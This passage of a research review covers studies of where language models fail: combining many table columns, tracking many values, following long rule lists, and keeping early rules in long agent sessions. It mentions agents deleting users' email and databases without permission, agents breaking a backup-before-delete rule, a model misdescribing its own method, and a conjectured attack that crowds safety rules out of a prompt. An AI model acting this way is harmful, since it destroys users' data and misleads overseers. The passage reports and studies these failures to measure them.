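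This result also makes it less clear that Claude fails because it has to combine many features. Almost any two of the 64 columns are enough to locate a point, so Claude could have ignored the other 62. The additional columns hurt its performance even though they were consistent with each other.

### Copying one column and combining many

The most informative comparison is the test in which one column contained the label. That column was among up to 60 others, in prompts that averaged 33,000 tokens and reached 63,000. The column headings were only numbers, so Claude presumably had to find which column matched the labels before it could copy the right values. It did this almost without error, but it could not make useful predictions from far fewer columns.

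The contrast between the two tests is less clear in the correlations. Claude's score had a correlation of −0.17 with the number of columns in the copying test, which the researchers call flat, and −0.21 in the projection test, which they call decisive. The slopes differ more, and over 60 columns they would amount to a drop of about 0.12 in the copying test and 0.54 in the projection test. The copying score also stayed near the maximum, while the projection score fell to the level of guessing.

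This counts against the simplest form of dilution, which would have weakened the influence of the label column as well. Dilution also poorly explains the results on the artificial tasks where information is spread across many columns, because attention weight that moves from one column to another lands on a value with much the same information. A wider table also lengthens every row equally, so the most similar rows keep their share of the tokens.

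Attention could still be diluted among the needed values themselves, because a head that reads many columns at once has to divide its weight between them. Nobody has measured attention weights on this task, and Garnelo and Czarnecki had no access to Claude's. Kutomanov describes some related evidence from much smaller networks. Gong and Zhang trained Transformers to judge whether an item matched the one n steps earlier, and found that the attention weights became more spread out as n grew. They linked the networks' memory limit to this spread.

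Prompt length is another confound, because wider tables made longer prompts, up to 103,000 tokens in the projection test. In the copying test, Claude could still look things up at similar lengths, but long prompts can harm reasoning even when lookup works. The rounding test is more helpful because rounding long decimals to one place removes many tokens but keeps all the columns. Rounding made no difference, so length is unlikely to be the main cause, though a direct test would vary the number of columns while holding the token count constant.

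### What Claude may have been doing

With two columns, Claude's predictions resembled those of simple methods that compare distances. The researchers gave it 60 labelled points from each artificial task, asked it to label a grid of 400 others, and compared its answers with those of 252 versions of classical methods. The closest match was a Gaussian process, which here gives nearby labelled points more influence on a prediction than distant ones. It agreed with Claude on 91.6% of the grid, while a method that copies the label of the nearest point agreed on 91.0%. Qwen3-235B also behaved most like distance-based methods, but the researchers tested it only with two columns.

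Earlier models also did well on tables with few columns. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) reports that Claude 3 and GPT-4 could beat random forests, which combine many decision trees, at predicting a number from two columns when only one column affected it.

On the 11 wider tables, no classical method matched more than 64.8% of Claude's answers. Garnelo and Czarnecki tried replacing a share of each method's predictions with the most common label, increasing the share as the number of columns grew. This raised agreement by at most 0.64 percentage points, so Claude wasn't simply applying a standard method and falling back on the most common label. It may still have been guessing, since this test would not capture guesses spread over several labels. The researchers acknowledge that a more structured form of guessing is possible and do not identify the mechanism.

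The amount of arithmetic could be part of the explanation. Nearest neighbours needs 57,600 subtractions to compare 30 new rows with 120 labelled ones across 16 columns, eight times as many as with two columns. A language model can't write out that many steps in one answer. Asking for a quarter of the new rows would still require 14,400 subtractions, which may be why smaller requests didn't help.

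So it matters whether extended reasoning was on, and the researchers don't say. They told Claude to analyse the data before answering and allowed 16,000 tokens for the reply, which left room for some visible working. But they also limited each request to 60 seconds, which probably ruled out long calculations.

Claude's descriptions of its method were often wrong. In a separate test on the 20 two-column tasks, the researchers asked Claude for its predictions and the rule behind them. Both matched the true pattern in six tasks. In four, the predictions were largely right but the stated rule was wrong. In the other ten, neither was right, so Claude failed half the tasks even with only two columns to combine.

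Nearly all of this evidence comes from one model, released in February 2026, and newer models may do better. Garnelo works for Fundamental Technologies, which develops models for tabular data, so she has a commercial interest in the conclusion that general language models are the wrong tool.

The loan prompt describes one applicant, names its fields and gives written rules, all of which should help the model. In these tables, Claude had to learn an unknown rule from unnamed columns of numbers, so knowing what income or debt means was no use. Sixteen columns is therefore not a limit on how many fields a loan decision can involve.

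### More values from a prompt of the same length

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) varied how many values a model had to report while keeping the data the same length. Their prompts contain a stream of updates to 46 categories, which they call keys. The key "tools" might have the value "ruler" at one point and "hammer" later. The model must report the latest value of certain keys, which the prompt names both before and after the stream. Each key gets 125 or 350 updates in mixed order, so the stream contains 5,750 or 16,100 updates regardless of how many keys the model is asked about.

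Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was nearly 100% when it had to track two keys, but below 5% with all 46. Accuracy is the share of values that are correct, so one mistake in a long list doesn't make the whole answer count as wrong. The other models' accuracy also fell, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of keys, though it fell more slowly for the larger models.

In a related test that varied the number of updates, most errors at low and moderate loads were older values of the same key. These are hard distractors, and psychologists call their effect proactive interference. But the old values alone can't explain the result at fixed length, because each key has just as many of them whether the model reports two keys or 46. Perhaps a model that knows in advance which two keys to report can process their updates differently as it reads, but can't do this for 46. The longer answer needed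 for 46 keys may also contribute to the errors. Wang and Sun propose that models have a limited capacity to resist interference, similar to human working memory, but they don't identify a mechanism inside the network.

Extended reasoning helped little, and in three of four pairs of models, the version that reasoned at length did no better than the ordinary one. Telling the models to forget the earlier updates also had little effect, but a made-up exchange that appeared to end the earlier task helped considerably.

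These experiments ended in May 2025. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 39 models and found that, in all of them, earlier values disrupted recall of later values more than later values disrupted recall of earlier ones. More than 97% of the wrong answers contained no sign of uncertainty. The bank's credit file would pose a similar problem if it listed a year of monthly balances for 12 accounts. Asking for the latest balance of one account should be safer than asking for all 12 at once.

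Each value in this test is a separate lookup, so the model never has to combine them. The results show that a model can become less accurate when it needs more values from the same data, but they don't measure how well it weighs those values against each other.

### Letting a program combine the columns

If the bank lets the model run code, the model can fit a logistic regression in a few lines and read the predictions instead of combining the columns itself. The classical methods in Garnelo and Czarnecki's tests worked well with 64 columns. Running code also lets the table stay out of the prompt. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that 100,000 rows with 20 columns would take about 16 million tokens, far more than a one-million-token context window can hold.

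The model must still recognise that a question calls for a prediction. *TopBench* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 779 questions such as what a new patient's insurance bill is likely to be, given a table of past bills. Models often looked for an existing record instead of predicting, and those with access to code frequently made the same mistake.

A program can also reduce the table before the model reads it. *Beyond the Vote* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) used a program to select the eight labelled rows closest to each new row and showed only those to four open models. The best model, Gemma3-27B, was right 85.3% of the time across 19 tables, while a vote among the eight labels, with closer rows given more weight, was right 85.5% of the time. Much of the model's accuracy came from the selection, which had already compared all the columns. When the eight labels split four against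 four, the model had no majority to follow, and Gemma3-27B beat the weighted vote by 3.6 points. It therefore made some use of the columns, but the gain was small.

*TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes a dedicated tabular model, with about 28 million parameters, whose structure suits the task of combining many features. The model first processes each column separately, together with the known labels, and then combines the values in each row into a single vector. Finally, it compares the vector of a new row with those of the labelled rows. This last stage handles only one vector per row, however wide the table is. The model also trained on about 35 million artificial tables with up to 100 columns, so its training included a great many examples of combining columns.

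This network also uses attention, and dilution can affect it. Qu and colleagues gave it one relevant example and a growing number of irrelevant ones. With ordinary softmax, accuracy fell. When they scaled the attention scores according to the number of rows, accuracy stayed at 100% even with 15,000 irrelevant examples. Attention therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning from tables if the model's design and training suit them.

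Extra training also helps general language models. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports that training on artificial tables raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by about 15 points. With 128 to 1,024 labelled examples, the trained model beat GPT-5-mini by about 12 points. However, *TabGemma* (2025), which describes another language model adapted to tables, reports weaker results on very large and wide ones.

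### Patient records

Clinical records are closer to the loan file because they mix measurements, reports and free text. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) tested models derived from Llama 2 on 2,400 hospital patients with one of four abdominal conditions. The models usually diagnosed best from the patient's history and a single type of examination. Llama 2 Chat identified 18.5 percentage points more cases of gallbladder inflammation with only the imaging reports than with all the information, and 21.6 points more cases of pancreatitis with only the laboratory results.

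The full record was longer and contained more kinds of information, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the harm. The researchers also chose the best examination for each disease after seeing the results, which makes the single examination look better than it would in practice. The models could also barely interpret laboratory values. Even with the normal range beside each value, Llama 2 Chat recognised only 26.5% of the low results as low, so adding laboratory results meant adding data that it often misread.

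Later studies mostly found the opposite. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) reports that the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 rose roughly linearly as they received more relevant information about a patient. In *MedClarify* (2026), hiding one of six kinds of information, such as symptoms or imaging, made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate. These studies show that more features can help a model when the features are relevant, though their cases came largely from exams and prepared datasets, which are tidier than hospital records.

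*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the 2024 hospital study, presents a larger test built from the same hospital's records. Models chose which examinations to request in 10,000 cases covering 19 conditions. The larger models reached 82–88%, and most models did better on the older four-condition test, where they received all the information at once. Newer models can evidently make good use of a full record, though the study didn't test whether they would do better with less information.

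Looking up facts in patient records is easier than predicting a patient's future from structured records. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) divided records of about 1,400 to 27,000 tokens into four groups by length. Llama 3.1 70B answered 96.4% of the questions correctly in the shortest group and 93.8% in the longest. In *ClinicRealm*, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 generally did worse than conventional models at predicting death and readmission from structured records. But the conventional models had trained on the full set of past patients, while the language models had no examples, so the gap doesn't measure how well the language models combined the fields.

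*Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models* found that models made much better treatment decisions when they received case summaries instead of the original medical reports. The summaries may have helped because they were shorter, because someone had already selected the relevant findings, or because they put those findings into a consistent form.

None of these studies isolates the effect of mixing different types of features. *Beyond the Vote* uses tables that mix numbers and categories but doesn't vary the mixture. A suitable experiment would compare 40 laboratory values with 40 fields that mix laboratory values, dates, codes and written remarks, while keeping the token count and the difficulty of the decision the same. Without such a test, the mix of types in the bank's 40 fields is only a plausible source of errors.

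## Controlled tests of how many instructions a model can follow

A model that almost always follows any single rule will still often break at least one in a long list by chance alone. Several recent tests show that models also follow each rule less reliably as the list grows, but the size of this effect depends heavily on what the rules require. The best models of early 2026 could include thousands of required words in a report, yet they broke at least one of seven rules of different kinds more than half the time.

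### What a falling score proves

If a model follows each of n rules with probability p, independently of the others, it follows all of them with probability pⁿ.

| Rate per rule | All 10 rules kept | All 15 (the loan prompt) | All 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 74% | 20% |
| 99% | 90% | 86% | 45% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 92% |

A fall from 82% to 20% is therefore not evidence that the rules interfere with each other unless the rate per rule also falls. Failures can also cluster, as when a model returns an empty answer and breaks most of its rules at once. Clustering makes the all-rules score higher than pⁿ for the same average rate.

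*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) introduces ManyIFEval, a test that combines 216 writing tasks with one to ten compatible instructions, such as including a keyword or using a set number of bullet points. A program checks whether each instruction was followed. GPT-4o's success rates on the 15 individual instructions range from 62% to 100%. If failures were independent, a model with these rates would follow every instruction about 58% of the time when given five and 34% when given ten. The measured rates, which appear to be GPT-4o's, were 57% and 21%.

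Independent errors can explain the result for five instructions, but for ten the measured score is about 13 points lower than they predict. The more likely explanation is that GPT-4o followed each instruction slightly less reliably when given ten. An average rate of 86% per instruction, compared with 90% on single instructions, is enough to produce the measured score. The longer lists may have contained more of the hard instructions, but that would explain the whole gap only if nearly every list held the ten hardest.

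#### How a model judge hides the decline

Many benchmarks use a second model to judge whether an answer follows the instructions. When Harada and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, it passed 81.5% of the answers to prompts with five instructions and 65.7% of those with ten. The program had passed 57.4% and 21.3%.

Given these figures, the judge must have passed at least 56% of the rule-breaking answers in both cases. It was apparently no more lenient with ten instructions, but there were many more such answers for it to miss. As a result, a 36-point decline appeared to be only 16 points.

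### From 500 required words to 5,000

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, tested much longer lists. In their benchmark, IFScale, a model writes a business report that must include every word on a list, exactly as given. The lists have 10 to 500 words, which the researchers took from American companies' annual filings. The score is the share of listed words that appear in the report, so small error rates multiplying across the list can't explain a decline.

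The best of the 20 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68% of the words when the list had 500. The researchers describe three patterns of decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 were nearly perfect until the list reached 150 words or more, then declined. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout dropped early, and models with this pattern levelled off at 7–15%.

Most errors on long lists were omissions. With 500 words on the list, Llama 4 Scout left out about 35 words for every one it used in the wrong form, such as "accountable" for "accountability". We would expect omissions if a rule had too little influence on the output, but a short report also causes them. Given a 500-word list, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list to include them all.

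Words in the last third of the list had higher error rates than words in the first third, especially when the list had 150 to 200 words. Above 300 words, the errors were spread more evenly.

Newer models do far better on this test. In 2026, Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, published *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Arize first reproduced the declines of three older models. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the required words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at about 750 and omitted nearly half at 2,000, while Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000.

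Many failures on the longest lists came from reports that were unfinished, blocked or never written, rather than from individual words being left out. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 occasionally stopped partway and wrote that the request was impractical, and a safety filter blocked some of Claude's answers because of combinations of words in the list. Arize made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 across all list lengths, so the exact limits are uncertain. Even if a model included 99% of the required words, almost no report with 5,000 of them would be perfect, because about 50 would be missing.

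### When the rules differ in kind

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models prompts with one to twelve rules drawn from 36 types, all checked by programs. One prompt asks for a short essay on renewable energy with no letter "e", exactly three paragraphs, no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Required words like these are an unusually easy type of rule.

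The average rate at which models kept each rule fits the formula 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1), where k is the number of rules. Each added rule lowers the rate by about 8% of its previous value, which gives 56% with four rules, 41% with eight and 29% with twelve. With eight rules, models kept all of them only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5's all-rules score fell below 50% at seven rules and Claude Opus 4.7's at six, while 12 of the 15 models fell below 50% at three rules or fewer.

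The type of rule made a large difference. Models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only rule and 90% of the time on average across all prompts. They produced the right number of paragraphs every time when that was the only rule, but only 40% of the time on average. This helps explain how GPT-5.5 could include thousands of required words and still fail at seven mixed rules. The number of rules is a poor measure of how demanding a prompt is unless the rules are of similar kinds.

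#### Accumulation or interference

Vasileva argues that the scores collapse because errors accumulate, and that interference between rules contributes little. Among prompts with the same number of rules, violations of different rules were only weakly correlated (0.067 on average). The strongest correlations were between rules that depend on the same feature of the answer. For example, a wrong sentence count breaks every rule that relies on it.

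This is good evidence against clashes between particular pairs of rules. But the average rate fell from 72% to 41% as the list grew, which suggests that every rule became harder to follow, so the rules apparently do affect each other.

Some of the fall comes from the tests themselves. All the rules govern the same text, and about 98% of random combinations of twelve were impossible to satisfy together. Vasileva excluded these, but many of the remaining combinations probably left little room for a valid answer. Some models also ran out of output tokens. With a larger allowance, DeepSeek V4 Pro's all-rules score first fell below 50% at five rules instead of three, and Claude Opus 4.7 moved from tenth place to second. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro failed prompts whose rules could all be satisfied, about half of the failures were refusals. A refusal or an unfinished answer breaks many rules at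 once, so it lowers the average rate even if no rule lost influence.

Asking a model to plan before writing made no consistent difference. With a second pass to correct the answer, models followed about one more rule, and taking the best of five answers added one or two. Five attempts gave only about two-fifths of the gain expected from independent attempts, because a model tended to fail on the same prompts each time. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) report a similar limit in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, where a correction step raised the share of instructions followed by up to 7 percentage points for two instructions and 4 for ten. They attribute much of the decline on longer lists to tension and conflict between the instructions.

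#### The same five rules in a longer list

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested prompts with up to 160 rules for a short essay. Every prompt included the same five rules, which set the word-count range, first word, closing sentence and number of paragraphs, and banned exclamation marks. Each of the other rules required or forbade a word. The table shows the percentage of essays that followed every rule. Its second row shows what Claude Sonnet 5 would have scored if its success rate on each rule had stayed constant.

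| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 75 | 24 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 at a constant rate per rule | 94 | 88 | 77 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92 | 83 | 31 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 59 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 73 | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 59 | 35 | 9 | 1 |

Accumulation therefore explains only part of the decline. The rules that Eliav added were also easier on average than the original five, so the true gap is probably wider than the table shows. Most convincingly, the score for the five unchanged rules alone also fell to about zero by the time the list reached 80 rules. Models that nearly always followed all five in a short list no longer followed them all in a long one, which comes close to constraint override.

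The word limit is another possible explanation. The essay had to include more and more required words, presumably within the same length range, so a model that included all of them may have written too much.

The number of rules mattered more than how they were presented, and no format was best for every model. With 160 rules, moving the list from the operator's instructions to the user's message raised the rate at which Claude Haiku followed each rule by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7, with no clear effect on Sonnet 5. When Gemini Flash received 40 or more rules as prose or a table, it often returned a fragment that looked like its own check of the rules instead of an essay.

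### Capacity measured in rules

Kutomanov tested GPT-4o mini with word-replacement rules that each applied to different text. The 2,958 prompts contained 642,430 words to replace, each counted as a separate trial.

Each trial has a known position for the word in the answer and for its rule in the list. A statistical model can therefore estimate the separate effects of text length, word position, the number of rules, their order and the share of words that need replacing. Ordinary rule-count tests mix these effects together. Kutomanov uses the fitted model to calculate an instruction capacity, with a margin of error. This capacity is the number of rules at which the language model still makes a given share of replacements correctly.

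GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 to 38 rules at 95% accuracy, and about half as many when every word in the text needed replacing. So with the same number of rules, the model made more mistakes when it had to apply them more often. Because these rules don't restrict each other, the decline is clearer evidence that a longer list makes the model less reliable at following each rule.

This capacity is much higher than the number of rules the model can reliably follow without a mistake. If each of 37 rules applied once and errors were independent, 95% accuracy would give a perfect answer only 15% of the time. GPT-4o mini is also a small model from 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about current models. Kutomanov hopes to use such measurements to calculate how much of a model's capacity a real prompt uses. That would require converting a rule such as the bank's rule about conflicting incomes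 into an equivalent number of word replacements, which nobody has done yet.

### One rule alongside a harder task

Giving a model another task can also make it break a rule. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models a writing task with a formatting rule and added a second task to the same prompt. The table shows how often the models followed the rule, as a percentage.

| Added task | Average prompt length in tokens | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
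|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 86 | 89 | 89 |
| One arithmetic problem | 139 | 84 | 79 | 82 |
| Five arithmetic problems | 393 | 67 | 72 | 70 |
| Summarising a news article | 892 | 78 | 79 | 87 |

The five problems did more harm than the article, although the prompt with the article was more than twice as long, so prompt length is a poor explanation. Mittal suggests that processing the second task weakens the rule's influence inside the network, but did not measure attention or any other internal quantity.

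Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the answer. Adding one problem lowered DeepSeek's success with a required closing phrase by 50 points, while compliance with bans on particular words held steady. Mittal compares this to people forgetting something they had planned to do later. The prompt's wording may partly explain the drop. It tells the model to end an essay with a certain phrase, then adds an arithmetic problem. A model that ends the essay correctly and then solves the problem fails the check, because the phrase no longer ends the whole answer. The test also used only six prompts for each type of rule.

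The rules also seemed to reduce accuracy on the added task. When models solved a single arithmetic problem, accuracy fell with a rule from 93% to 86% for o4-mini, from 88% to 84% for DeepSeek and from 94% to 83% for Llama. A much larger drop for o4-mini, from 93% to 27%, comes from comparing one problem without a rule to three problems with a rule.

#### Repeating the rules at the end

Mittal also tried a prompt that labelled the rule as important at the top and added a reminder at the end. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%, often higher than with no added task. But the new prompt also dropped the original writing task, which gave the models less to do and removed the conflict over where the answer ends. The rise therefore isn't strong evidence that the rule had merely lost influence.

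A separate experiment gives a better estimate of the reminder's effect. Mittal combined up to five rules with up to three arithmetic problems and changed only whether the prompt ended with a general reminder. The reminder raised the share of answers that kept every rule by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. In individual conditions, the effect ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20, but each condition had only ten prompts.

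Repeating instructions may work better than telling the model to remember them. Kutomanov describes a 2024 study, MMMT-IF, in which users added up to six formatting instructions over up to 20 turns of dialogue. Repeating all of them at the end raised the share that models followed by an average of 22.3 percentage points. Some of that gain probably came from putting the scattered instructions in one place, so the model no longer had to find them.

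### Requirements in code and agent prompts

The rules in these tests are mostly arbitrary, but *Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) used requirements that software developers have good reasons to impose. Coding agents built the same web service, with 19 operations, under up to three structural requirements: how to divide the code into layers, which database to use, and which library should handle the data. The researchers then ran 291 checks on how the finished service behaved.

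When all three requirements were added, the share of checks passed by the capable combinations of model and agent software fell by an average of 30 percentage points. GPT-5.2 passed 78% of checks with no added requirements, 49% with one, 27% with two and 48% with three. The rise between two and three requirements may be due to chance, because each level had only 12 runs.

The desired behaviour never changed, so the requirements clearly made the main task harder, but they also created more work. An agent that must store data through a particular library has more code to get right, and faults in handling data caused about 45% of the logic failures. Harada and colleagues added up to six style rules, such as a maximum line length, to short programming problems. Models broke more of the rules as the list grew, but their programs still passed the functional tests about as often as before. A required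 database affects how a program works far more than a maximum line length does.

The amount of context doesn't explain the losses well either. GPT-5-mini used about 13 times as many tokens with the OpenHands agent system as with a simpler one, yet it lost 14 points with OpenHands and 28 with the simpler one. Qwen3-Coder-Next lost slightly more with OpenHands than with the simpler one.

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 707 prompts based on the instructions of 50 real agent applications. The prompts average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. o1-mini followed the largest share of individual constraints, 59.8%, but only 37.5% of conditional constraints and 43.2% of those about tool use. It followed every constraint in 26.9% of the prompts.

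If failures had been independent and every prompt had 12 constraints, that last figure would have been about 0.2%. The failures must therefore have been concentrated in some prompts, perhaps because those were harder or contained more constraints. In such a case, an average rate per rule can be very misleading. A bank that assumed independence and calculated from its own average would expect almost every answer to break a rule, when about a quarter broke none.

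Compliance also fell in longer prompts, but the researchers didn't test short versions of the same prompts, so length may not be the cause. For the same reason, they can't tell whether a rule was overridden or the model would have broken it anyway. GPT-4o judged compliance with the constraints that a program couldn't check, which may have inflated the scores. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

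### From artificial rules to rules that matter

Researchers choose rules such as word bans and paragraph counts because a program can check them. To use the lower income figure in the loan prompt, the model must detect that the form and the tax return disagree. The low scores on conditional constraints in AGENTIF suggest that rules that depend on a condition like this are harder to follow than most, and none of the purely artificial tests measures this difficulty.

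The all-rules score also treats every violation as equally serious. A letter that is one word too long fails in the same way as a letter sent without the loan officer's approval. None of these studies varied the importance of a rule, so they don't show whether models protect the important rules when they can't keep them all. Vasileva warns that attackers could add many demands to a prompt to crowd out its safety rules, but this remains a conjecture because her experiments contain no safety rules.

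Models followed prohibitions well in both Vasileva's and Mittal's tests, but how well a model keeps a prohibition probably depends on how likely it was to do the forbidden thing anyway. In Vasileva's test, models given only one rule avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time but a forbidden letter of the alphabet only 47% of the time. An essay rarely needs one particular word, but it is hard to write without a common letter. A rule like "Send nothing to the applicant until a loan officer confirms" may be closer to the ban on a letter, because writing to the applicant is the natural last step of a loan case.

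The bank can still apply these studies' methods to its own rules. It could test each of the 15 rules alone, then with the other 14, and then with neutral text of the same length in place of the other 14. This would distinguish rules the model can't follow even alone from rules it breaks because of the other rules or the longer prompt. But to follow all 15 rules in 95% of cases, the model must follow each one about 99.7% of the time, assuming errors are independent. Confirming that rate for a single rule would take roughly 900 test cases without a violation.

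## Simulated agent sessions: rules stated early and broken later

Agents break early rules in long sessions for two main reasons. Compaction may delete the rule, or the rule may still be in the context but no longer affect what the agent does. The evidence for deletion is much stronger. Agents that lose a rule in compaction often do what it forbade, and they stop when experimenters put the rule back. How often agents break a rule that is still in the context varies greatly between models and rules, and the cause is less certain.

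The tests of long rule lists put all the rules in one prompt, immediately before the answer. In an agent session, the rule comes first and other work follows, sometimes for dozens of turns. Several experiments from 2026 simulate such sessions with well-meaning users and check whether the agent still follows the rule later.

### Prohibitions and requirements in a debugging session

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, had 12 models help a software team investigate a fault in a web application. In the second turn, the user told the model to read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required the model to begin every reply with "STATUS:", end it with an audit tag, and include an incident number. The other five banned bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person and the word "however".

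The user then kept asking the model to continue. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user requested a full written account of the incident, which tested all eight rules at once, and a program checked the reply. The 4,416 trials came in three versions, or arms:

- Arm A contained only the conversation.
- Arm B added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens that the model didn't need.
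- Arm C replaced these with 20 descriptions of monitoring tools, similar in structure and slightly longer, to separate the effect of the tools' subject from the effect of extra tokens.

The table shows how often Mistral Large 3 followed each rule in Arm A, as a percentage of 30 trials.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 | 100 | 100 |
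| End with the audit tag | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| No bullet points | 73 | 33 | 20 |
| No code blocks | 100 | 77 | 53 |
| No headings | 100 | 93 | 87 |
| No first person | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| No "however" | 100 | 97 | 100 |

Compliance fell steeply for only two of the five prohibitions in the table, the bans on bullet points and code blocks. This supports a narrower claim than Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay and requirements persist. Models often use bullet points and code blocks in technical summaries, so these two bans probably go against a stronger tendency than the other three do.

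Gamage recorded each rule separately for only three other models, and their results were mixed. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point ban fell from 60% to 10%, but it also left out the required audit tag in more than half of its replies at every depth. Nemotron 120B followed the requirements better at turn 25 than at turn 5. Gemma 4 31B had only two violations in 363 trials. GPT-4o mini broke at least one rule in every trial, even at turn 5, so the length of the session can't have caused its failures.

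#### Whether dilution caused the decline

Gamage attributes the decline to attention dilution. Across all the models, the number of tokens in the context predicted failures, and the number of turns did not improve the prediction. But Mistral's results fit this explanation poorly. At turn 5, the 10,000 extra tokens in Arm B lowered its compliance with the bullet-point ban from 73% to 50%. From turn 10 onwards, the extra tokens never lowered compliance, which was 20% in both arms by turn 25. The extra tokens had a much larger effect on Qwen, which followed the ban only 10% of the time at turn 5.

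Arm C suggests that the content of the added text matters more than its length. Gamage ran it on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, where the cloud tools had raised the share of trials with a broken rule by 12.7 and 7.3 percentage points. The monitoring tools produced 38% of that increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama. Gamage did not run Arm C on Mistral, Qwen or Nemotron, so the paper doesn't show whether the same is true of the models whose bullet-point failures led to its main claim.

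Models may be copying their own earlier replies, which could explain the results without dilution. After ten replies that begin with "STATUS:", a model has ten examples to copy. Obeying a ban on bulleted lists leaves no such example, but breaking it once leaves a list that the model may imitate. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this effect from dilution. Replacing the model's earlier replies with ones that follow every rule would be a suitable test.

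The rules limit what the results show about safety. Gamage uses formatting rules as a stand-in for rules such as never revealing a password, because a program can check formatting and safety training doesn't cover it. But models are trained not to reveal passwords, so the results may not carry over to rules like that one. Although the paper describes the rules as part of the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions at the top of the context, the model read them from a file through a tool. A model may reasonably give such a file less authority than the system prompt.

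### Fifty turns of ordinary conversation

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) built 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, using rules that real users had given to chatbots, such as avoiding pronouns. In every turn, the simulated user asks an everyday question, and a second model judges whether the reply follows all the rules in force. The table shows how far accuracy fell from the first turn to the last, both for the average of 11 models and for the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

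| How the rules arrive | Average fall (%) | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26 | 11–12 |
| Three rules at the start | 38 | 25 |
| One rule at the start, two more later | 63 | 40 |
| Rules added and replaced at random | 27 | 9 |

The third row exaggerates the effect of a long conversation, because the models start with one rule and end with three. But the timing of the rules also seems to matter. Once all three rules were in force, models did worse than when they received all three at the start.

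Some of these failures may have occurred because the rule was no longer in the context. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software removed the oldest turns, including any rules in them. The random arrangement avoids this problem because no rule in force was more than 15 turns old. Accuracy still fell by 27% in that arrangement, so models do break rules that are in the context.

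In another arrangement, a new rule replaced the old one every five or ten turns. Each time, the models' accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even after 40 turns. It then fell again, usually faster than it had at the start of the conversation.

### Resuming a task with an old rule

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested a rule's age separately from the session's length. They chose tasks with real consequences because deployed agents have already deleted users' email and databases without permission. In one of their 103 scenarios, the user asks the agent to back up a data file before deleting it, and later asks it to resume the task.

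The researchers varied the length of the session and the wording of the second request. In the long sessions, about 6,000 tokens of harmless chat on subjects such as Kyoto's authors and Bauhaus architecture separated the two requests. The second request repeated the rule about the backup in half of the sessions and asked only for the deletion in the other half. The original rule stayed in the context, word for word, in every session. A program checked the agent's tool calls and the final state of the files. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task but broke the rule.

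| Model | Short, restated | Short, not restated | Long, restated | Long, not restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 17.5 | 25.0 |

GPT-5.5 failed only when a long chat separated the rule from the new request and the request gave no hint that a rule existed. Length alone does not explain these failures, because the model broke the rule in only 1.0% of long sessions where the user restated it. In short sessions, leaving out the restatement did not increase failures. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, failing more often in long sessions even when the user restated the rule.

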